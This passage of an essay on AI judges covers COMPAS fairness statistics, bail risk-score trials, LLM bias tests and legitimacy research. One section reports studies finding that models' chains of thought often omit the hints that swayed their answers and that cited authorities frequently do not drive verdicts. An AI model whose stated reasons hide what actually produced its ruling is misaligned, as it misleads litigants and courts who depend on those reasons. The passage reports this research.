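The warning about minorities partly reflects *Machine Bias*, an investigation ProPublica had published two months earlier. It opened with Brisha Borden, a black teenager who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and Vernon Prater, a white man with a record of armed robbery who had shoplifted from a hardware store. COMPAS rated Borden at high risk of reoffending and Prater at low risk. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

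To find out whether this was typical, ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years. Here, "high-risk" includes medium scores, as in ProPublica's main analysis.

- The *base rate* (p) is the share of a group that reoffends.
- The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend.
- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the score nevertheless rates high-risk.
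- The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of people who do reoffend whom the score rates low-risk.

These are the figures from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, with the base rates calculated from its counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica stressed the last two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, now called Equivant, objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics ignored the groups' different base rates. It preferred to compare the PPV, by which a high-risk rating meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

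*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data. This inflates the base rates and the PPVs but matters much less for the two error rates, which ProPublica calculated separately among those who reoffended and those who didn't.

### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two complaints are mathematically connected. The derivation takes three steps:

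1. In a group of N people, pN reoffend. The score catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so it makes pN(1 − FNR) correct high-risk ratings.
2. Among all high-risk ratings, a share PPV is correct and a share 1 − PPV is wrong. For each correct rating there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones.
3. The number of people who don't reoffend is (1 − p)N. Dividing the wrong high-risk ratings by this number gives the false positive rate:

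FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60% of the people it labels high-risk reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 40% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.4). But half of group A reoffends, and only 30% of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly rated high-risk | 300 | 180 |
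| Wrongly rated high-risk | 200 | 120 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| FPR | 200/500 = 0.40 | 120/700 ≈ 0.17 |

A high-risk rating is equally likely to be correct in both groups (equal positive predictive value, or PPV), and the score catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people in group A who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk as those in group B. To lower A's false positive rate to B's without changing the PPV, the score would have to miss 74% of A's reoffenders instead of 40%. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the score makes no false alarms.

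With Broward County's base rates of 51% and 39%, the same PPV and FNR would give false positive rates of 42% and 26%. So a good part of the gap ProPublica found would have remained even if COMPAS's high-risk predictions had been equally reliable for both groups and it had identified the same share of reoffenders in each.

A court can't work out from the calculation which measure to equalise. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A defendant who would not have reoffended has reason to care about false positives. A judge who reads "high-risk" in a report needs it to mean the same for everyone, and a future victim would worry most about the reoffenders the score misses.

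The best measure also depends on what the court does with the rating. If a high-risk rating adds twelve months in jail, harmless members of group A serve an extra 4.8 months on average and those of group B about 2.1. If the rating instead leads to a place on a drug treatment programme, the people with a complaint may be those wrongly rated low-risk.

The formula also cannot be used to check whether the base rates are right. ProPublica counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them again. If police arrest black people more often for the same conduct, some of the score's "correct" predictions reflect how police behave rather than who reoffends.

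None of this is a reason to prefer human judges, because the formula applies to anyone who sorts people into two categories. A judge who jails some defendants and releases others also has a false positive rate for each race. If she is equally reliable for groups with different base rates, her error rates will differ too, but nobody shows them to her. The critics of computation are right that someone has to choose between the measures on moral grounds. But judges who have never seen the figures haven't made that choice either, and a computer can apply whichever measure people choose.

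### The estimate from New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known case for computation. It simulates letting a machine-learning model choose which defendants to jail before trial. Besides the cut in jailing that Posner and Saran cite, the paper estimates that crime could have fallen by up to 24.7% with as many people in jail as before. It also estimates that the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

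Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The judge may have noticed something missing from the data, so a jailed defendant could be more dangerous than a released one with the same record. Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The model ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk and picks ten more to jail. Because all 90 were actually released, researchers can count the crimes committed by the remaining 80 and compare them with those committed by the strict judge's 80. This method can estimate the effect of jailing more people than the lenient judge did, but estimating the effect of jailing fewer requires assumptions about defendants whom even lenient judges kept in jail.

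Whether people can predict recidivism as well as algorithms seems to depend on the conditions. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated an experiment in which laypeople had matched the algorithms, and got the same result. But algorithms did better on three other datasets, and their lead was especially large when people didn't learn immediately whether each guess was right, as is usually the case for judges.

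### What judges do with the scores

Since Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, field studies have tested the more limited step of giving judges a score they are free to ignore. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers provided the PSA in a randomly chosen half of first hearings after arrest. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among defendants with a risk score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% were granted release without cash bail when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. But new crime was almost the same (28% of cases with the score, 27% without), and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness didn't measurably change either.

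Griffin and colleagues' best guess is that the PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County and that bail rarely deterred anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without cash bail but not if they had to pay. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a 2024 analysis of the same trial, found that the score didn't significantly improve the accuracy of judges' bail decisions and that the score alone did worse than the judges. These findings show that a court can't assume the score it buys will perform like the one in a famous study. They don't refute the New York estimate, which concerned a different and more elaborate model.

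In a Utah trial of 9,855 cases, judges deciding on paper, without a hearing, were much harsher than the PSA. According to Imai and colleagues' figures, when judges didn't see the score, they imposed cash bail in 52.7% of all cases where the PSA would have recommended release. When they saw the score, the figure was 46.1% of all cases. As a share of only the cases where the PSA favored release, judges imposed cash bail in about 80% without the score and 72% with it.

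*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that judges differed widely in how often they followed the recommendations. When the recommendation was release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70%. The judges who followed the recommendations most released over three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, yet their defendants reoffended at the same rate. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more.

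That is the best recent evidence for relying more on scores. It is consistent with the Dane County result if many defendants would behave the same whatever the judge decided. But in that case, telling judges to release more people might achieve much of the gain without a score.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. Scores can also bring out a judge's bias, which an audit of the score alone would not detect. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* recounts an experiment with invented defendants in which seeing risk information lowered the chance of jail from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for poor ones.

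### Changing only the name

An LLM reads the whole file, so it may react to a party's sex or origin even when nobody asks it to. Hu, Xue and colleagues tested for this in *LLMs on Trial* (2025), using 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They varied 65 kinds of detail one at a time, including the defendant's sex and ethnicity and whether the court broadcast the trial, and left out offences where a detail might be legally relevant. Sixteen models then proposed sentences for the resulting 177,100 versions.

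Hu and colleagues found severe unfairness in all the models, with the strongest biases related to personal characteristics. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones were more biased, perhaps because the human sentences contained similar biases and these models had learned them.

*Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) gave four models a Czech divorce case and asked how the parents should share care of the children. One version called the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent1 and Parent2. When one parent had repeatedly hurt the other, GPT-5 nano gave the violent parent an average of 2% of the care time if that parent was Adam and 22% if it was Eve. Without the names, the violent parent got 15% in Adam's position and 5% in Eve's, so the names seem to have reversed which position got more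 time. But each average comes from at most 20 runs, and the answers about Eve varied enormously. Harašta and colleagues used mostly small, cheap models and call their results preliminary.

Passing this test doesn't settle the COMPAS dispute. COMPAS doesn't ask about race, so changing only a defendant's race wouldn't change the score, and the false positive rates would still be 45% and 23%. A court needs to test both whether the system reacts to a party's group and how its errors are distributed among real people.

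### Who chooses

Someone always sets the measure, if only by choosing a cut-off score. ProPublica found that black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating from COMPAS. When it counted only the top scores as high-risk, they were three times as likely. A court that buys a product with a fixed cut-off lets the supplier decide how to divide the errors between groups.

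The PSA separates the two jobs better, since its ratings are the same everywhere but each jurisdiction decides what to do with them. Imai and colleagues would also have decision-makers state how much each outcome matters. Suppose legislators decide that imposing cash bail on someone does a fifth as much harm as a new crime. In the simplest version of the calculation, a judge should then impose bail only if it lowers the chance of a crime by more than 20 percentage points. The judge should impose it on a defendant whose risk would drop from 30% to 5%, but not on one whose risk is 60% either way. An ordinary risk score would rank these defendants in the opposite order, because it measures only the risk after release.

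A computer can do that subtraction, but people who answer to the public have to choose the "fifth" and decide which facts may count and which error rates must be equal. A legislature or a court's rule-making body should publish these choices before anyone signs a contract, so that suppliers can show whether their systems comply.

The same choice arises in civil courts. For a system that decides building disputes, a false positive might be an order that a customer pay money she didn't owe. If claims against customers without a lawyer are more often justified than claims against those with one, orders that are equally reliable for both groups will again produce unequal error rates. A civil court can at least measure both kinds of error, using closed files on which its experienced judges agree, because it can still determine whether a customer owed the money after ordering her to pay. In criminal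 cases, jailing a defendant prevents the court from learning what he would have done if released.

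## Ask whether the losing party gets reasons and a hearing

The public can use error rates to see how a court treats groups of people, but a homeowner who has just lost her case over the bathroom floor wants to know why she lost and whether the judge considered what she said. Courts normally answer her by holding a hearing and giving reasons.

Reasons and a hearing may lead the losing party to accept the ruling, and may also give her good grounds to accept it. People call both the acceptance and the grounds for it "legitimacy", but one can occur without the other. She may accept a bad ruling because the judge was charming, or reject a sound one because the judge was rude. Researchers can measure acceptance by asking people, but whether a court deserves it depends on the quality of its rulings and procedure, and on its right to decide.

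### What reasons are for

Reasons justify the result to the loser. She can see what counted against her, even if she disagrees, if the judge writes that she thanked the builder by text for the extra work and that his account of the price never changed. Reasons also make a proper appeal possible, since a higher court can't easily correct a misreading of the precedent on slight defects unless the judgment shows how the judge read it. And they guide people outside the case, such as other builders, who learn to get a price in writing.

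Having to give reasons restricts the judge too. A judge who starts writing up a result and finds no respectable argument for it has to think again. American judges say such an opinion "won't write".

The duty to give reasons has limits. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), the US Supreme Court accepted a judge's very brief reasons for a prison sentence, and juries in common-law countries usually give none. Legal systems evidently let other safeguards, such as the agreement of twelve citizens, make up for missing reasons.

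The standard a machine's explanation must meet depends on why the court owes the losing party an explanation. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) examine utilitarian, rights-based and relational theories of that duty. A utilitarian might accept any explanation that helps people find mistakes, whoever or whatever wrote it. Someone who thinks the court owes her reasons as a matter of dignity may want an explanation that addresses her as a person who can answer back, and a model can at least write in that way. If the duty comes from the relationship between judge and litigant, a better-written explanation from a machine may still not fulfill it.

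An explanation can also be faithful to the rules and still give the refused person no recourse, as *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out. Suppose the builder loses both because his claim is late and because he can't prove that the homeowner agreed to the price. If the judgment mentions only the missing proof, he may spend money finding a witness and then lose again.

### Explaining an output and giving judgment

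Researchers try to explain an AI system's output by listing the inputs that influenced it most, training a simpler model to imitate the system, or looking for a change to the input that would have produced a different output. In the homeowner's case, the first technique might produce "text message 0.41, photographs 0.22", which would show her how much each input mattered but give her no reasoning to challenge on appeal.

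Paar, who denies that AI can find facts as a judge does, also denies that such explanations amount to judicial reasoning:

1. A judge has to explain in ordinary language which facts she found proved, why she believed the evidence, and how the law applies.
2. Many techniques for explaining AI only let outsiders look in. Publishing a program's code is like handing the parties the court file and leaving them to work out the reasons.
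3. An LLM can write an explanation in ordinary language, so the form of a judgment isn't the obstacle.
4. But a judge's reasons are part of the decision. The need to justify a result limits which results the judge may reach, so whoever decides the case must also justify the decision.
5. An AI system can't find facts or apply law in the way a judge does. It therefore makes no judicial decision, and there is nothing for judicial reasons to justify.

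The argument depends heavily on the fifth step. Paar grants that if AI could master the facts and the law, it could feasibly write up the result. Anyone who thinks GPT-5 applied the law in the car accident case therefore has little cause to deny that it could give legal reasons for its ruling. The fourth step is more useful to an examiner because it implies that reasons must have some real connection to the decision.

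The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that the duty to give reasons limits automation. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), a court's authority to bind the parties depends on a case-specific justification that "a human judge has authored and can defend". De Oliveira argues that statistical systems can't supply this justification because their outputs are correlations. AI may support the decision but not replace the human reasoning that gives the judgment its legal force.

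That last premise is close to Ebrahimi Afrouzi's and has the same problem, since a statistical description of how a system works doesn't rule out a description in terms of reasons. Without the premise, De Oliveira would need another argument for why the author has to be human. De Oliveira would also need to explain "authored", because many American judges sign opinions that their clerks drafted. Presumably a judge can become the author by checking the reasons and adopting them. If so, a judge who checked a model's draft just as carefully would meet the standard, but one who signed even a perfect draft unread would not. The two judgments might be identical, so a court could enforce the standard only by keeping a record of how its judges worked.

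### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

An explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to a reader, and faithful if it reflects what produced the output. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that an unfaithful explanation in law can look principled while hiding biased or arbitrary patterns.

Many models write a chain of thought, a text that works through the problem, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a faithful chain by the route that information takes:

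prompt → chain of thought → answer

If something in the case file influences an AI system's answer directly, rather than through its written reasoning, that reasoning may be a rationalisation. Researchers can test for this by altering the reasoning steps and checking whether the answer changes.

They can also plant a hint and check whether the model's chain of thought acknowledges it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints that pointed to an answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier research had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both now old models.

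A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A court that publishes only the final opinion might therefore omit the part that mentions what swayed the model. The exact percentages are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. The questions also came from general and scientific exams, and few were about law.

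Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested seven open-weight models by keeping the facts of a case the same and switching the legal authority. For example, they might ask whether the facts violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, then whether the same facts violated the ban on torture. They also used US Supreme Court cases and confidentiality agreements. When told to name the authority they relied on, the models named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of outputs. Yet in the human rights and Supreme Court cases, switching the authority changed their verdicts only 30% to 76.7% of the time.

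These figures sound worse than they are. Facts may violate both articles or neither, and the verdict should then stay the same. Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases in which the two right answers differed. For the confidentiality agreements, the verdict changed in 50% to 66.7% of these cases, where a perfect model would have scored 100%. But ordinary mistakes could explain most of the shortfall. Suppose that a model has a probability *a* of being right on each question and that its mistakes are unrelated. Its two verdicts will differ if both are right or both are wrong, which happens in a share

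a² + (1 − a)²

of these cases. The models' accuracy on the agreements was 57.7% to 76.7%, which gives 51% to 64%, close to what Sadhu and colleagues observed. The models may have considered the clause and misread it.

In another test, the researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the rest of the text alone. This changed the models' answers in at most 21.7% of cases. A good lawyer's answer might not have changed either, since the text still contained the facts and the argument.

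The study shows that these models name the right authority almost automatically, so a correct citation is little evidence that the authority affected the verdict. But the samples were small, and the largest model had 70 billion parameters, modest by current standards. In the car accident case, GPT-5's rulings did change whenever the governing law changed.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the wider research as finding that reasoning models are more faithful than others but "far from perfect". Faithfulness seems to depend on how difficult the task is. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, but a model may also go on writing long after it has settled on an answer. The reasons a model gives in a routine claim may therefore be a weaker guide to how it decided than those it gives in a hard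 one.

Sometimes the court can't see the reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) examined a commercial model whose supplier charged for substantial hidden reasoning but never disclosed it. A court could require disclosure in its contract. But it shouldn't rely on other models to grade the reasons, because the same study found that LLM graders agreed with one another far more than with trained human graders. The LLM graders also scored the hardest step too generously, that of deciding whether a restriction on free expression was proportionate to its purpose.

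### Hutcheson's hunch

Human judges' stated reasons may not be more faithful to how they decide. In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929) described how he decided cases as a federal trial judge in Texas. He settled the easy ones more or less by rule of thumb. In the hard ones he studied all the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch, which he called an "intuitive flash of understanding". Then he looked for legal categories that would support the result. In one patent case he announced from the bench that he would do this, which annoyed one of the lawyers. His hunch was that the patent was valid, and he supported it with so much legal logic that even that lawyer's side accepted the ruling.

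Hutcheson distinguished a judge's decision from the "apologia" for it, the reasons the judge gives. He had known judges with very sound judgment whose rulings higher courts upheld, but hardly ever for the reasons those judges had given.

This is one man's account of himself, and he enjoyed shocking his colleagues. He compared his method to that of a judge in Rabelais who decides cases by throwing dice. But there is also experimental evidence. The judges in the original war crimes study, which Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-4o, never mentioned the sympathy that seems to have influenced them.

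Hutcheson waited for the hunch only after he had read everything, so it wasn't a whim. Ralli (2025), in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, treats intuition as a skill that repeatedly guides a good judge to the right path. People usually need feedback to develop such a skill, and trial judges get little except when someone appeals. Yablon (1990), in *Justifying the Judge's Hunch*, considers skill alongside two other models of discretion, expediency and creativity. A judge who is being creative can't defend a hunch by saying that such hunches are usually right, because there may be no right answer.

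Paar replies to the realists that the duty to give reasons still constrains a judge who starts from a hunch, because she can't issue a ruling she can't justify. That seems right, but it also helps the case for an AI judge. A system could reject any draft ruling for which it finds no sound legal argument, and the duty would then constrain it in much the same way.

### A cause, or a sound public ground

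If judges often decide first and justify afterwards, perhaps a legal reason doesn't have to be what caused the decision. Mathematicians accept a proof if every step holds, however its author came up with it. Volokh takes a similar view of judgments. If the builder sued a year too late, any judge would have had to dismiss the claim, so he has little to complain about even if the judge also disliked him.

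This works much less well when the law leaves the judge a choice. Suppose the judge refuses the homeowner her extra fortnight, saying that the case has already dragged on. That is a sound reason, but if the judge actually refused because of the homeowner's accent, it hides the real reason.

Courts don't let other people justify a decision with a reason that wasn't the real one. An employer who had a good reason to dismiss an employee can still lose a discrimination claim if the real reason was the employee's race. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't add a citizenship question to the census for the reason it had given, because that reason seemed contrived.

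Reasons also matter for later cases. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 1995 that giving a reason commits a person, at least provisionally, to deciding other cases covered by that reason in the same way. If a court says that a builder lost because he had no written price, other customers will plan accordingly. They don't need to know what happened inside the judge's mind or the model, as long as the court decides the next case about an unwritten price the same way.

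An examiner can test both by altering files, as in the tests of whether the system applies the law, but using the reasons in the ruling to choose what to alter. If the only stated ground no longer holds, the ruling should change. If the ruling gave two grounds and each was enough, it should change only when neither holds. It should stay the same when the examiner changes something irrelevant that it never mentioned, such as the homeowner's accent in the recording.

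An appeal court could offer the loser of an AI ruling a rerun of the case with details changed, to check for hidden reasons behind the decision. Nobody can do this reliably with a human judge, who would remember the first version of the case. The check would only catch influences that somebody thought to test for.

### Voice, neutrality, respect and trust

A hearing gives the court information, such as the homeowner's answer about what she said on the doorstep. Fuller thought it also made adjudication distinctive, because it lets the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. On his view, an automated hearing would be pointless if the machine couldn't respond to reasons. A model that changes its ruling when someone makes a good point does respond to reasons, at least in its behaviour.

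The psychologist Tom Tyler studied what fair procedure does for people who deal with the law. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and about half of them again a year later. Their view of the authorities' legitimacy, in the sense of acceptance, depended more on whether they thought the police and courts had treated them fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted. In this and later work, Tyler found that four things matter most:

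- *Voice* is the chance to tell one's side before the decision.
- *Neutrality* means that the judge applies the rules consistently and without bias, and lets people see this.
- *Respect* means courtesy, and taking people's rights seriously.
- *Trust* is the belief that the judge sincerely wants to do the right thing.

An AI judge might do well on neutrality, though *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* raises the question of how a court could stop parties who know a lot about AI from gaining an unfair advantage. Developers can easily make an AI judge polite. Trust is harder, because it concerns the judge's motives and it isn't clear that a model has any.

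In a 1990 experiment by E. Allan Lind and colleagues, participants found a procedure fairer if they could give their opinion before the experimenter set them a target. Even those who could speak only after the experimenter had decided found it fairer than those who couldn't speak. Other research suggests that people have to feel that someone is really listening for speaking to have this effect.

### A day in robot court

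Does any of this still work when the judge is a machine? To find out, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments in the United States. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 people to reflect the population's age, gender, race and politics. Each read one story about John Smith, who is 25 and always loses:

- In arbitration, he fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says has a smudge on the lens.
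- He has to stay in jail until his trial, after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car.
- He gets the maximum of fifteen years for manslaughter, because a bank teller died of a heart attack when he waved a gun at her.

Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, and the story described both as highly competent. John either had a hearing or didn't. In the algorithm's hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The decision was either intelligible, with a flowchart that anyone could use to see how much each factor mattered, or too complex to describe in simple terms.

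Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Having an algorithm decide lowered the rating by 0.47 points on average, while a hearing and an intelligible decision each raised it by about 0.3. The gap between human and algorithm was 0.35 for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence, but the variation among these gaps could be due to chance. The kind of case affected ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. Chen and colleagues' regression implies a rating of 4.4 for the algorithm that sentenced John and only 3.6 for the human arbitrator who refused him a refund, which may be because people distrust arbitration.

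The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and 5,086 people. The overall gap was 0.58. These average ratings also come from the regression results:

| Procedure | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Decision not intelligible | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Decision intelligible | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

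Neither improvement closed the gap between a human and an algorithm that followed the same procedure, because the human's ratings rose too, apparently by slightly more, though the difference wasn't significant. Chen and colleagues use "algorithmic offsetting" to describe a different comparison, in which participants rated an algorithm that offered both a hearing and an intelligible decision about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. That result is encouraging for a court that now decides thousands of small claims on paper because it can't afford hearings, but much less relevant to one that already listens to people and explains its decisions.

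Chen and colleagues also estimated why people preferred the human. The belief that the algorithm was less accurate accounted for 29% of the gap, and the belief that it was less thorough for 27%. Doubts about whether it understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and doubts about whether he had a voice for only 2%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that the data can't confirm. If they are roughly right, many participants didn't believe the story's assurances about the algorithm, and a good public record might change their minds.

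The experiments are less informative about written reasons. "Intelligible" meant that people could follow the method, and the stories didn't differ in whether John received a justification. The experiments also predate ChatGPT, and few participants could have imagined a machine that would answer John in plain English.

### Asking bystanders and asking losers

Newer studies mostly find the same preference for human judges. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) showed 264 people online a legal decision and varied who they said had made it. Participants rated decisions attributed to AI judges significantly less fair, both in procedure and in how they treated people. This partly supports Lord Sumption's prediction that people would accept defeat less readily from a machine, although these participants hadn't lost anything themselves.

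American findings are mixed on who objects to AI judges. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which people generally preferred human judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did, perhaps because they had more reason to worry about human bias. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) lists research in which people trusted AI-assisted judges less than judges who relied on their own expertise, and worried that AI would amplify bias. It also reports that over 70% of court users supported AI for auxiliary tasks, so people may welcome AI for clerical work but still object to judges using it.

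Such averages may hide large differences between kinds of dispute. Researchers in Japan have asked people how acceptable an AI decision would be in 46 different legal disputes. A small claims court would learn more from people's answers about disputes over building work than from their answers about judges in general.

Nearly all these people were judging someone else's case, and those who face a penalty themselves may see it differently. In a laboratory game, players could contribute to a common fund or break the rules and risk a penalty. Players who had committed serious violations preferred an algorithm to a human punisher when they didn't know how severe the penalty would be. Participants found the two about equally fair, except that a human who chose a milder penalty seemed fairer. A defendant who fears a harsh judge might reason similarly, though a penalty in a game is much less serious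 than a prison sentence.

Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied people whose side had lost policy debates rather than court cases. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of the issues, and a display showed those experiences next to the predicted support for each policy. All 181 participants in the experiment saw decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who explored the display considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more.

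### Why acceptance isn't enough

An administrator can learn from such studies whether people are likely to tolerate a system and what would make that easier. This matters because a court can't settle disputes if people ignore its orders. Real litigants would be better evidence than volunteers reading about John Smith. A court testing a system could ask the losers a month later whether they accept the ruling, and check whether they have paid.

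Even if all the losing parties had paid, the court might not deserve their compliance. They can see whether the judge was polite and let them speak, but they often can't tell whether the ruling was right. Some of Lind's participants felt better about a procedure because they got to speak, even though what they said could no longer affect the decision. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that designers could exploit this by providing long hearings that never change the outcome and soothing but false explanations. A supplier whose contract rewards high satisfaction scores would have an incentive to build such a system, perhaps without intending to deceive anyone.

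People can also wrongly reject an accurate system because they assume it makes more mistakes than a human. Historically, wide acceptance has been poor evidence that a procedure is good. Medieval Europeans long accepted trial by ordeal, in which the accused might carry a hot iron and a priest would inspect the burn a few days later.

An examiner can test whether a hearing deserves the loser's confidence by choosing cases in which a party said something at the hearing that should change the result. The examiner runs the system on each case twice, once with only the written file and once with the hearing transcript added. If the rulings stay the same, the hearing makes losing easier to accept but doesn't affect the decision.

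## Check who may lawfully judge and who answers for error

The power to judge comes from appointment or the parties' agreement, not from holding useful hearings and giving honest reasons. Suppose a leading construction lawyer lives next door to the builder and the homeowner. She listens to both of them, gets the facts right and writes a flawless opinion. The homeowner can ignore it, because nobody had appointed the lawyer to decide such cases and neither party had agreed to be bound by her decision. If a mediocre deputy judge later orders the same outcome, bailiffs will enforce it.

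Courts require a judge to have lawful authority, even when someone without it seems to have judged well. In *Nguyen v. United States* (2003), three judges had unanimously upheld two drug convictions on appeal. One was an experienced federal judge from the Northern Mariana Islands whom the president had appointed for ten years, but only judges with life tenure could lawfully sit on that panel. The US Supreme Court set the judgment aside and ordered a new hearing, even though the other two judges would have been enough to decide the appeal and nobody had to show that the third had made a mistake.

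A current dispute in Nevada involves the same distinction. Unelected officials called hearing masters approve many of the state's evictions. *Many Nevada evictions are OK'ed by unelected hearing masters* (Mueller, 2026) reports that lawyers are suing on the ground that this breaches the state constitution. Their argument would hold even if the hearing masters decided every eviction correctly. Software would also be unelected, so the case matters to anyone planning to automate evictions there.

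### What comes with the office

A judge's appointment comes with duties and protections. For an AI judge, each of these would have to apply to the system, the company that developed it or the court that uses it.

| Part of the office | System | Developer | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A statute could name one version of it | A statute could name the company, but its staff and products keep changing | Its judges have one already, but usually can't pass their power on |
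| Oath | It can produce the words | Its directors can make promises, and pay if they break them | Its judges have sworn one |
| Independence | It has no salary or career to threaten | It has customers, investors and lawsuits of its own | Its judges have legal protection, which helps only if they control the system |
| Discipline | Retraining may correct it but doesn't punish it | The state can fine it or end the contract | The usual procedures apply to its judges |
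| Appeal | A higher court can review its rulings if they come with reasons and a record | Not applicable | A higher court can review its rulings |
| Removal | Anyone with access can switch it off | The state can end the contract | Removing a judge is slow and difficult |

Appeal is easy to extend to an AI system, because a higher court reviews the ruling and not the person who made it. The oath, which mattered so much to Coke, suits an AI system poorly, because it binds people through shame at breaking it or fear of the consequences. A legislature may decide to do without an oath, but it should then say what replaces it.

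A legislature could presumably appoint software to a judicial office, since the law already lets companies own land and sign contracts. But it would have to name a specific version, because if it appointed "the current model", the developer would in effect appoint a new judge with every update.

Most countries make judges hard to dismiss so that a minister can't remove one after losing a case. An AI system that judges cases would need similar protection, but the court must also be able to stop using it the same day if it starts treating every handwritten receipt as worthless. The law could let the court's own judges suspend a system immediately when it fails a test they published beforehand, but require the full procedure for replacing it with another.

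### The law in Europe

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people a right to an independent and impartial tribunal "established by law". An administrator therefore can't make an AI system a judge by buying a licence, however good its rulings are, unless a legislature has acted first.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't create an AI judge or clearly forbid one. It classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, and developers and users of those systems have to test them, keep records and provide for human oversight. Annex III, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists these uses, which include helping courts to research and interpret the facts and the law, and to apply the law to a particular case. According to Recital 61, the decision itself "must remain a human-driven activity".

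A recital explains the purpose of an EU law and guides its interpretation, but it imposes no duty by itself. The requirement of a human decision appears only in a recital of the Act. The binding text regulates AI assistance, and its list of banned practices doesn't include AI judges. The EU's data protection law comes closer to a ban. It gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal effects, but a member state can authorise such decisions by law if the law provides suitable safeguards.

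The rules for high-risk uses do not yet apply. EU legislators postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as their start date for the uses in Annex III. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, systems already in use by then are exempt unless someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court that buys a system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the rules apply. A careful court would write them into its contract now.

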